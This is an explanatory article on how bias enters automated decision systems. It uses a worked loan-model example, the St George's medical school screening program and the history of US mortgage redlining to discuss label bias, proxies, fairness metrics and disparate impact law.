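# How Bias Enters Automated Decisions: Incentives, Designers and Records of Past Discrimination

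## What bias in a decision algorithm is and how it gets in

Algorithmic bias usually means unfair or lopsided results from decision algorithms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term for unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal results that follow lines such as race or gender. A decision algorithm is a procedure, written by hand or learned from data, whose score or other output decides or guides how an organisation treats a person. A bank may use one to grant or refuse credit, a hospital to choose patients for extra care, and an employer to sort applications.

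A decision algorithm can disfavour women or an ethnic minority even if nobody programmed it to. Bias gets in through the incentives of those who commission or run the system, the choices of those who design it, and the records of past discrimination it learns from. Building a small decision algorithm from the beginning helps show where each of these has its effect.

### Building a loan model

The managers of a hypothetical lender want to lose less money on loans that fail. Before a computer can predict which loans will fail, somebody has to define "fail" as a recorded quantity. That quantity is the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict and that stands in for what its users care about. The lender's collections staff already put a default flag on troubled accounts, so the team building the model uses that flag as the label.

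Next the team gathers training data, the past records from which the model will learn its rule. It finds 2,000 old accounts, 1,200 from a district called Hill and 800 from a district called Dock. It also chooses features, the pieces of information about a person that the model uses as input. A real lender would use many features, but this example uses only the borrower's district.

Fitting the model means finding the pattern that links the features to the label, which takes only division when there is a single feature. Hill has 120 flags on 1,200 accounts, so every Hill applicant gets a score of 10%. Dock has 320 flags on 800 accounts, so every Dock applicant gets 40%. The managers then need a cut-off to turn these scores into decisions. A repaid loan earns them $200 and a failed one loses $600, so a loan breaks even when the chance of failure is 25% (0.75 × $200 = 0.25 × $600). The lender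 therefore approves Hill applicants and rejects Dock applicants. If the next 2,000 applicants have the same mix as the old borrowers, it will reject 800 of them.

The lender will now collect no new repayment records from Dock, so its future data cannot correct the 40%. It sees outcomes only for people it approved earlier (the problem of selective labels), and its decisions shape the data used to train its next model (a feedback loop).

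### Wrong on average, or unfair

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias neutrally, as systematic departure from some norm or standard. By this definition, we can't say whether a model is biased until we specify the standard, and a model can be biased by one standard but not by another. By a statistical standard, a model is biased if its errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out on average. By a moral standard, it is biased if it treats people unfairly.

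Judged against its own records, the loan model has no statistical bias, because it predicts 40% for Dock and 40% of Dock accounts carry a flag. But suppose that years ago a manager who distrusted Dock told the staff to flag accounts there after one missed payment, and accounts in Hill only after three. If three missed payments count as failure in both districts, Dock has 160 failures, not 320, and its true rate is 20%. The model predicts the flags correctly but overestimates the failure rate, which is what the lender cares about, by 20 percentage points. At 20%, Dock falls below the cut-off, and each loan there would have earned $40 on average.

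The town also has two ethnic groups, A and B, with 1,000 borrowers each. In group A, 800 live in Hill and 200 in Dock, while in group B, 400 live in Hill and 600 in Dock. So 20% of group A and 60% of group B lose their loans because of the crooked flag. This is label bias, which arises when the gap between the recorded label and the quantity of interest differs between groups.

In a different version of the story, the staff flagged everybody by the same rule, and Dock residents really do fail to repay 40% of the time, because for decades other lenders offered them credit only at ruinous rates and many still carry the debt. Better measurement would not change that figure. The model is accurate about both the record and the world, but it still further disadvantages people who suffered an old injustice. Whether the lender may refuse them on that ground is a moral question that more data will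 not settle. Fazelpour and Danks also distinguish bias in the world from bias in measuring it.

How the owner uses a score also matters. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that measures success by first-year grades will give them low scores. Using those scores for admission or financial aid then harms these students, but using the same code to decide who gets extra support may help them.

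### Three routes

Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that bias can enter at any stage, from the choice of problem to the use of the result. The encyclopedia entry likewise lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths, and the loan example supports both sources. Many AI researchers, however, blame only the data. In June 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the criticism by saying that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Stinson considers this remark typical.

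In the data route, bias enters because the training data records earlier discrimination or its effects. The old flagging rule came in with the records, and fitting the model carried it into the scores. In the designer route, bias enters through the assumptions and choices of the people who build the system. The loan team assumed that a flag meant the same thing all over town and chose district as its feature. Designers also choose how to measure success when fitting the model. As Fazelpour and Danks point out, a model tuned for the fewest errors overall can differ from one tuned to spread its errors evenly.

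Bias enters through incentives when people build or tune the system for what its owner gains or saves. This mainly affects the goal and the cut-off. The 25% cut-off reflects the lender's $600 loss on a bad loan but not the harm a refusal does to a person who would have repaid. mathbabe's *Big Data’s Disparate Impact* (2014), a blog post by a former advertising modeller, also describes how modellers see the profit but not the effect on people.

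The routes overlap, as the choice of a cheap label shows. Suppose an analyst distrusts the flags and proposes to recount missed payments from the original account histories, at a cost of $50,000. The recount would bring back 800 Dock loans at $40 each, or $32,000 in the first year. Managers who answer for this year's profit say no. Keeping the flag is now a design choice that saves the owner money, and the flag itself is a product of past discrimination, so it makes little sense to attribute the bias to only one route. Health-care firms that used cost as a label for illness made a similar choice on a far larger scale.

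Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, even where it is a poor guide to skill, because the information is free. Employers then pass over qualified candidates from groups that attend highly regarded universities less often.

### Two earlier schemes

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential scheme, drawn from 17 computer systems, that sorts bias by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system does, in society or in the people who write the software. Technical bias comes from the technology itself, such as a screen too small to show every option or a misused random number generator, or from forcing human concepts into code, such as reducing a vague idea to a formula. Emergent bias appears in use, when users or circumstances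 differ from what the designers expected, such as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

The emergent class covers a kind of bias that fits poorly into the three routes. If the lender sold its model to a town whose dock district had become the expensive one, the scores would be wrong there even with no prejudice in the records and no fault in the original design. "Emergent" describes this problem better than blaming the buyer's careless assumption would. The 1996 scheme is weaker on motive. It has no separate class for the managers' unwillingness to spend the $50,000, and it puts an engineer's untested assumption in the same class as a society's long history of discrimination, although the remedies differ.

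Another reason Stinson finds the scheme too coarse is that one bias can fit all three categories. Boston used a phone app called Street Bump to find potholes by detecting bumps as people drove. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent more reports. That could count as preexisting bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (the app needs certain phones) or emergent bias (the users were not the ones the designers expected). Stinson proposes asking separately who is responsible for a bias and where in the system it occurs.

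Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, focus on how bias gets into models that learn from data. They follow the steps of building a model, starting with the choice of target, the outcome to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, illustrates how this choice can introduce bias with the example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If immigrants live further from work on average, this definition counts against them even where they do the job better.

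Training data can introduce bias in two ways. Past judgments may carry prejudice, as at a London medical school whose program copied the judgments of its earlier selectors, or the sample may be skewed. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm with few older employees, whose best older workers have different credentials from its best young ones. A model fitted to the firm's records will mostly learn the credentials of good young workers. Features cause harm when they are too crude to identify the able members of a group, as with university reputation, while proxies cause harm even when the model works well.

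This account locates faults more precisely than the other two, and it is the only one of the three to identify models that discriminate because they are accurate. It is less useful for hand-written rules, which have no training data, and for what happens after release. Its "masking" category covers owners who use a model to hide deliberate discrimination, but it has no category for owners who only want to save money. The cost of better information does come up in the testimony, however.

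### Why deleting race does not remove it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. The loan model has no input for ethnicity, yet it refuses members of B three times as often as members of A because district stands in for ethnicity. B makes up half of all borrowers but three quarters of those in Dock. Adding a second feature can make the proxy more accurate, even if neither feature looks like ethnicity on its own. If 60% of B and 20% of A use a particular mobile network, whatever their district, then nine in ten Dock borrowers on that network belong to B.

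The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *How big data is unfair* that race and gender are "redundantly encoded" in any sufficiently rich set of features. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study that predicted the sexual orientation of Facebook users from their lists of friends.

A proxy can do harm without any machine learning. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and the great majority of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Alphabetical order did no harm of this kind in a university exam where every hall had the same desks and lighting.

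Deleting the proxies as well would often remove information that the decision needs. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that distance from home to work was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature because housing in the United States is racially segregated, and lost some accuracy. Other firms kept it, according to Barocas and Selbst, who see no obvious point at which a correlation with race becomes too strong, or a feature becomes relevant enough to justify using it anyway.

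### Calibration against equal error rates

If deleting inputs does not work, one can test the outputs instead. Two tests dominate the debate, and the loan model passes one and fails the other. Suppose from here on that the flags are accurate and that A and B default at the same rate within each district.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in Hill (score 10%) | 800 | 400 |
| Live in Dock (score 40%) | 200 | 600 |
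| Would default | 160 | 280 |
| Would repay, but refused | 120 of 840 (14%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| Would default, but approved | 80 of 160 (50%) | 40 of 280 (14%) |

A model is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This model is calibrated, so a score of 40% means a 40% default rate in both A and B. Error rates are equal if the lender refuses the same share of good payers in each group and approves the same share of defaulters. This model's error rates are far from equal, because the lender refuses half of the good payers in B and one in seven in A.

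No cleverer fitting would remove the conflict, which is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who default (16% for A, 28% for B). Let *v* be the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and *m* the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. The refused defaulters then make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and the refused good payers are (1 − *v*)/*v* times as many. Dividing by all the good payers, 1 − *p*, gives the share of good payers refused:

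*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Calibration holds *v* at 40% in both groups. Unless the base rate *p* is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect, *f* and *m* cannot both be equal across the groups. Lenders rarely meet either condition. Fazelpour and Danks trace the general result to papers from 2016 and 2017.

Those papers followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, denied that it was unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the two sides differed mainly over which standard of fairness to use. ProPublica looked at error rates, while Northpointe looked at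 calibration, which lets a judge read "high risk" the same way for every defendant.

Philosophers still disagree about which standard to give up. Some hold that calibration is the only one of these statistical tests that fairness requires. Others reply that everybody belongs to many groups at once, so a score calibrated for A and B may still run too high for, say, the women in B. Both tests also compare the score with the recorded label, so the model would have looked just as well calibrated if the flags had been biased. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

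### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts for these problems. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group without adequate justification.

The loan model involves no disparate treatment, since it has no input for ethnicity. Its refusal rates, 20% against 60%, would be the starting point of a disparate impact claim. Barocas and Selbst explain that in employment law, the employer can answer such a claim by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. By analogy, the lender would be exposed if its flags counted missed payments differently in the two districts, because counting them alike is fairer and predicts better. If the flags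 already counted them alike, the lender would have a much stronger defence.

The two concepts can also conflict. To refuse good payers from B no more often than those from A, the lender could approve five in seven of B's Dock applicants by lottery. It would then have to ask applicants their ethnicity and treat neighbours with the same score differently because of it. The lender would lose about $51,000 on the lottery and would approve three quarters of B's defaulters, compared with half of A's. Cofone, a legal scholar, calls this a paradox because avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring the trait, while avoiding disparate impact means taking it into account. Cofone proposes altering the training data before fitting the model.

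Federal regulators' approach to disparate impact in lending has recently changed. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), a law review article on credit pricing, reported that both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed disparate impact claims. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the credit act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautioned that courts might not accept the bureau's reading of the statute.

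## St George's Medical School: a program built to copy past selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen application forms. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. A quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so most people's chances depended on the first reading of the form. Franglen did some of that reading himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors.

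Franglen studied how he and his colleagues picked people for interview, wrote rules to imitate their choices, and kept adjusting the rules until the results matched. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, reports a 90 to 95% correlation between the program's gradings and the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

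This was much like training a model, except that Franglen did the fitting by hand. The old application files served as training data, and the panel's grade was the label.

### From first warnings to a public finding

Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, writes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He adds that in 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned that it discriminated, and that his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum also describes an internal review in which staff noticed that the program gave weight to name and place of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article in Times Higher Education,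 reported that the school later maintained it had no idea the program contained a racial element. That claim is hard to reconcile with Evans's warning.

In 1986 Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke published evidence of racial and sexual discrimination in student selection at London medical schools, according to *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, from City St George's. Collier had also been asking the dean about a handwritten number on the forms of the people he interviewed. That November he passed an office where Evans was processing applications and noticed questions on the screen about an applicant's sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Low scores were better, so the applicant would get an interview if entered as a Caucasian man and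 a rejection if entered as a non-Caucasian woman.

Collier and Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The BMJ editorial dates their report to December 1986. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1988). The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but chose not to serve it with a formal notice. St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down. Collier's colleagues ostracised him and told him he had lost any chance of a professorship, but he later became a professor and received a public apology.

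### Fifteen points for a name

The national application form did not ask about race, so the system inferred it from surname and place of birth, and sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, according to IEEE Spectrum, and women lost 3 points on average. Together these make 18 points, the gap Collier saw on the screen.

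As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview in this way. The BMJ editorial attributes these losses to sex or race, while Younge counts all 60 as non-Caucasian. If these applicants would have done as well at interview as everyone else, 60 lost interviews meant about 42 lost offers a year. Sixty is 3% of all applicants. The share among applicants with non-European names must have been much higher, but nobody could calculate it because those applicants had not been counted.

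### Why the best copy needs a penalty

An invented example shows how a programmer could arrive at such a rule just by trying to match a panel. Suppose a school has 200 old application forms, 160 from people with European names and 40 from people with other names. Each form shows an exam mark. Two assessors split the forms and grade them, and the school interviews anyone with a grade of 70 or more. The first assessor uses the exam mark as the grade. The second does the same for applicants with European names but takes off 20 points for everyone else. Of the 40 applicants with non-European names, ten have a mark of 65, ten have 75, ten have 85 and ten have 95, and each assessor grades five from each group of ten.

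The programmer wants a formula that reproduces the grades, and tries the exam mark minus a penalty *c* for a non-European name. On the 20 such forms that the first assessor read, the formula is wrong by *c* points. On the 20 that the second assessor read, it is wrong by 20 − *c*. A common measure of fit adds up the squared errors:

*E*(*c*) = 20*c*² + 20(20 − *c*)²

The total is 8,000 with no penalty and falls to its minimum of 4,000 at *c* = 10, the average of what the two assessors took off. The programmer therefore deducts 10 points from everyone with a non-European name, without holding any view about them.

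The penalty would be the same if the school had 400 such applicants instead of 40. Lumley (2018), a statistician, made this point in a mock interview that seems to be about Amazon's résumé tool until the last line shows it is about St George's. A program of this kind should estimate each person's probability of acceptance, which depends on the past selectors' bias, not on the number of applicants in each group.

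The formula produces these interviews for the 40 applicants with non-European names:

| Exam mark | Applicants | Interviewed by the assessors | Interviewed with the 10-point penalty | Interviewed with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

High agreement with the panel does not show that a program is fair. The programs with and without the penalty each make the same decision as the assessors on 190 of the 200 forms, or 95%. The program without the penalty differs from the assessors only on the ten people whom the second assessor turned away because of their names. An agreement rate like Franglen's 90 to 95% could not have shown whether the remaining disagreement was random inconsistency or the correction of an injustice.

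### Did the program add any bias?

The BMJ editorial argues that the program added no bias and was "merely reflecting" bias already in the selection system. The totals in the table fit this description, since the assessors and the program with the penalty each select 20 people for interview, but they don't select the same 20. An applicant with a mark of 75 used to have an even chance of getting the fair assessor, and now has no chance. Applicants with 85 gain from the same change.

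The totals match only because the example has equal numbers at 75 and 85. With 16 applicants at 75 and 4 at 85, the assessors would still interview 20 people, while the program would interview 14. It would then be harsher than the panel it copied, even though it used the panel's average penalty. An overall correlation cannot settle which of these cases was closer to St George's. (With police records, training on past decisions can even reverse the bias.)

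The program also preserved the panel's habits. Assessors retire or change their minds, but in 1986 St George's was still applying patterns that Franglen had found in the 1970s. Many staff regarded the machine as unquestionable, and when Collier asked the dean about it, the dean said Collier would not understand it. Franglen, the program's author, seems to have known about the problem. When Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse", though it is unclear whether he meant the program or the panel.

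St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London schools, but this is weak evidence that its first screening was fair, because many of them got in later on their exam grades. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains the higher share by clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

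The comparison with Westminster suggests that selection elsewhere may have been worse, even without a program. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After statistical controls, applicants from ethnic minorities were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. St George's had given up its program by then, so the national disadvantage did not depend on Franglen's code. The editorial was therefore probably right about the origin of the bias. Its "merely" is harder to defend, because applying a single penalty to everyone removed the chance that an applicant would get a fairer reader.

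### What each route contributed

The prejudice came from the data, the panel's past gradings, but the program could reproduce it only through an input the designer had provided. If the programmer in the example had no column for names, the best available formula would have no penalty and would interview 30 people. In a real set of applications, other details, such as the applicant's school, might have allowed the formula to reproduce some of the penalty.

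The school automated selection to save labour, and this aim also influenced what the program was built to predict. Because the program was meant to replace the panel's work, the panel's own grades became the natural target. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) suggest that predicting a human judgment instead of the outcome itself may be the most important way in which designers accidentally introduce disparate impact.

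In medicine, however, it is hard to find a better target than past decisions. Keir, Hu and colleagues trained a model on a New York medical school's past decisions about whom to interview (*Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, 2023). Like Franglen, they hoped to reduce inconsistency. The model matched 88% of decisions on applications not used in training. They considered predicting later results such as honours or exam scores, but there is no agreed measure of a good doctor, and these results exist only for students, who are far fewer than applicants.

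Keir and colleagues left out names and birthplaces so that the model could not learn to penalise applicants for them. But they included whether an applicant had a strong connection to the institution, such as a relative on the staff, and this was among the model's most important features. A model that copies selectors can therefore preserve their favouritism as well as their prejudice. Keir and colleagues also warn that reducing variability may help against individual bias but does not remove systemic bias, and might make it worse.

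### Code as evidence

An outsider can rarely prove why a person rejected an applicant because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people lie about their motives and often do not know them. Statistical evidence also has limits. In one experiment, researchers sent employers made-up résumés that were identical apart from the names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more interview calls than those with African-American-sounding names. This is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it does not prove that a particular employer discriminated against a particular applicant.

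An investigator can change one characteristic of an applicant, run the program again and see whether the decision changes, all without understanding the code. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the "screener", which scores each person, from the "trainer", the procedure that builds the screener from past data. Investigators can examine both, including which records the designers used, what they chose to predict and which inputs they allowed. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove.

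Collier ran the same experiment decades earlier on Evans's screen. No human assessor could have graded that form twice, once as a white man's and once as a black woman's, without remembering the first grading. Burke and Collier's earlier paper had accused several other London medical schools, but the school the commission found guilty was St George's, which had its rule in a computer. IEEE Spectrum concludes that the school's discrimination came to light only because it was in a program.

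The test worked so well because ethnicity was an explicit input. In the loan model from the previous section, changing an applicant from group A to group B would leave the score unchanged, because the model uses district as a proxy for group. To detect bias through a proxy like that, an investigator has to compare average results between groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form, and the national admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990. Kleinberg and colleagues add that such information can also help a program correct for prejudice. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black pupils than the pupils' later grades justify, only an algorithm that has access to race can learn to adjust for it.

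Someone also has to examine the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues want rules that make organisations store their training data and models and open them to examination, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect. At St George's the evidence was available for four years, but many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias effectively. Collier found the bias because a door was open. The commission recommended that everyone who takes part in computer-aided selection should find out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.

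## Mortgage lending after redlining: past government policy in credit data

The prejudice in the St George's program came from a few selectors at one school. In American mortgage lending, federal officials wrote prejudice into the rules of a national program, and those rules affected which families owned homes. Lenders now train models on the financial records of those families' children and grandchildren.

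Redlining means refusing people credit because of who lives in their neighbourhood. The name probably comes from the red shading on government maps from the 1930s, although scholars disagree about how much those maps mattered.

### Two federal agencies

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) began in 1933 as an emergency program. It bought the mortgages of people who had fallen behind on payments during the Depression and refinanced them on easier terms. By the time it stopped lending in June 1936, it had done this for nearly one in five homeowners with a mortgage.

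Between 1935 and 1940 the HOLC also mapped 239 cities with the help of local brokers and appraisers and graded each neighbourhood from A (least risky for a lender) to D (most risky, shaded red). Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, quote a 1937 appraisal manual that describes C areas as suffering "infiltration of a lower grade population" and D areas as places where this had already happened. Almost all black residents of the mapped cities lived in D areas, but so did half the white residents of major cities.

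The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders against default but made no loans itself. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. Congress told the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans, and the agency wrote manuals to define what that meant. The 1934 manual listed "the ingress of undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the things that could spoil a neighbourhood, and gave a higher rating to mortgages in places protected against it. One form of protection was a covenant, a clause in the deeds that barred black people from living there.

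The Federal Housing Administration's underwriting manual was a decision algorithm on paper. Underwriters used it to rate a property and its surroundings, and the rating helped determine whether a family got a cheap loan. By 1949 the agency was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

### From a refused loan to a credit score

Imagine two families with the same income in 1950. One buys a house in a white suburb with a 25-year FHA-insured loan. The other lives in a district that the FHA avoids, cannot find a loan it can afford, and rents. By 1975 the first family owns its house outright and can borrow against it or help its children with a down payment. The children then get cheaper mortgages, and each monthly payment adds to their credit files. The second family has paid for housing just as regularly, but it owns no house, and rent usually doesn't appear in a credit file. Its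 children start with less cash and a thin file, one that covers few loans or few years.

According to MIT Sloan, American lenders price a mortgage by the borrower's credit score and down payment, both of which are typically lower for black buyers. These differences then enter a lender's model as inputs.

The gap in home ownership was still wide in 2017, when 43.0% of African-American households and 48.4% of Latino households owned their home, compared with 72.4% of majority households, according to slides by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) for *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Unequal access to credit in one period becomes unequal credit data in the next, and this feedback loop can continue after the policy that started it has ended. Blattner and Nelson (2021) call this "credit score hysteresis" in *How Costly is Noise?*

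Economists have studied the steps between redlining and today's credit data separately. None of the studies below follows a family from a mortgage refusal in the 1930s to a credit score today, so it is uncertain how much of the present gap stems from redlining.

### Comparing the two sides of a line

Officials tended to draw the maps' lines where neighbourhoods already differed and the differences were growing, so comparing D areas with neighbouring C areas does not isolate the effect of the maps. Along borders between C and D areas, the gap in the black share of residents rose from 3 percentage points in 1910 to 7 in 1930, before the maps existed.

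Aaronson and colleagues therefore needed a comparison group. They used digitised maps of 149 cities and a century of census data to compare the quarter-mile strips on each side of every HOLC border. They then drew a grid over each city and selected grid lines that were not HOLC borders, giving most weight to those whose two sides had differed up to 1930 in the same way as those of real borders. If the differences across the real borders and the comparison lines followed the same path until the maps were drawn and diverged afterwards, the maps are a plausible cause.

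By 1970, the racial gap across C–D borders had grown by 11.1 percentage points relative to the lookalike borders, and 2 to 3 points of that remained in 2010. Home ownership on the D side stayed 3 to 4 points lower until 1980, while the gap across the lookalike borders closed. House values on the D side were about 16% lower in 1930, 27% lower in 1980 and less than 3% lower in 2010.

The effect on homeownership was larger between B and C areas, where hardly any black people lived before the maps. The gap there was still 7 to 8 percentage points in 2010. It falls to 3.5 points when the comparison includes only borders that officials had little apparent reason to draw, such as lines that merely closed a shape on the map. There were almost no differences across those borders before 1930, so they make a cleaner test, but they may not be typical.

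Aaronson and colleagues also compared cities just above and just below 40,000 people, the minimum size the HOLC mapped. In 1930, home ownership averaged 48% in the 27 larger cities and 46% in the 26 smaller ones. By 1980 the mapped cities had fallen behind, at 55% against 58%. The researchers found no such reversal around a population of 25,000, which was not a cutoff for mapping.

Even on these estimates, the maps could account for only 15 to 30% of the gap in home ownership between whole C and D areas from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values. Many of the effects faded after 1970, perhaps because of the fair-lending laws that Congress passed between 1968 and 1977.

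### The maps or the manual

Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) argue in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that scholars have blamed the wrong agency for redlining. The FHA destroyed its records of where it had insured loans, so the researchers used county land registries. They collected records of over 16,000 loans made by the HOLC or insured by the FHA in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, and matched borrowers to the census to find their race.

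| | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | Black borrowers identified among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which drew the redlining maps, lent to black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, or better, while the FHA hardly served them. Roughly a quarter of the FHA loans could not be matched to the census, but that cannot explain a difference this large.

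The dates are also evidence against the idea that the HOLC's maps caused the lending pattern. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before its mapping project began. The FHA began insuring loans in 1935, the HOLC finished its maps of these three cities in 1937 or 1938, and the FHA's pattern was much the same before and after. A map of Greensboro in the FHA's surviving papers has a red pencil line across the city, with nearly every insured loan on one side of it.

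Eleven of the black borrowers in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a prosperous suburb built for black residents near a black college. Its deeds barred white occupants, and its streets did not connect to the neighbourhood next door. The FHA could accept black borrowers if they were separated enough from white ones, which gave developers a reason to build more segregated neighbourhoods.

It is unclear whether private lenders saw the HOLC maps. A Chicago real estate official wrote to the head of the mapping project that he hoped to "borrow" a map when the project head wasn't looking. Aaronson and colleagues cite the letter as a sign that some lenders got access to the maps. Fishback and colleagues agree with the historian Amy Hillier, who thinks it shows that the HOLC had a policy against sharing them.

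These findings conflict less than they appear to. If the FHA drew its lines along the same streets as the HOLC, a comparison across the border measures the effects of both agencies, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge. In Chicago, for which a comparable FHA map survives, the two agencies gave the same grade to areas where about 82% of the population lived. The FHA may therefore have caused much of the damage along the borders. The result for cities near 40,000 people is harder to explain this way, since the FHA was a national program, but that result is based on 53 small cities.

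Based on the loan records, the FHA is more likely to have been the main cause, with the HOLC's maps adding some harm. Segregation existed before either agency. The NBER summary *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) reports that the maps locked in existing patterns. The federal government contributed by tying cheap, long-term credit to those patterns.

### Accurate prediction of unequal circumstances

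A credit model can disadvantage the descendants of excluded families simply by predicting well. Suppose 100 borrowers have the same credit score and an old model gives each a 6% chance of default. A more flexible model separates the 60 with long credit histories, who default 4% of the time, from the 40 with short ones, who default 9% of the time. The average is still 6%, but the first group now looks safer and the second riskier. If 35 of the 50 white borrowers and 25 of the 50 black borrowers have long histories, the new model benefits 70% of the white borrowers but only 50% of the black borrowers.

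Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found a similar pattern in real American mortgages. They predicted default with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning. Switching to machine learning lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of black and Hispanic borrowers, according to their summary on the economics site VoxEU.

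A flexible model could produce this result by finding real relationships between borrowers' finances and default that the older model missed, or by inferring race from the other features and using it as a predictor. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the first, so preventing the model from inferring race would leave most of the disparity in place.

They also simulated what lenders would do with the new predictions. Interest rates varied more, both between racial groups and within them. But machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, because it identified creditworthy people whom the older model had grouped with bad risks. Whether the new technology is worse for black and Hispanic borrowers depends on how one weighs a more expensive loan against no loan.

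### Noisy scores from thin files

A model may also have less information about some people than about others. Blattner and Nelson combined credit reports on 50 million Americans with property records and marketing data that showed which groups people belonged to. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. The score did 7 to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters.

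To get around the problem of selective labels, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether rejected mortgage applicants later defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. Banks also lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, so Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to see whether borrowers near the cut-off repay.

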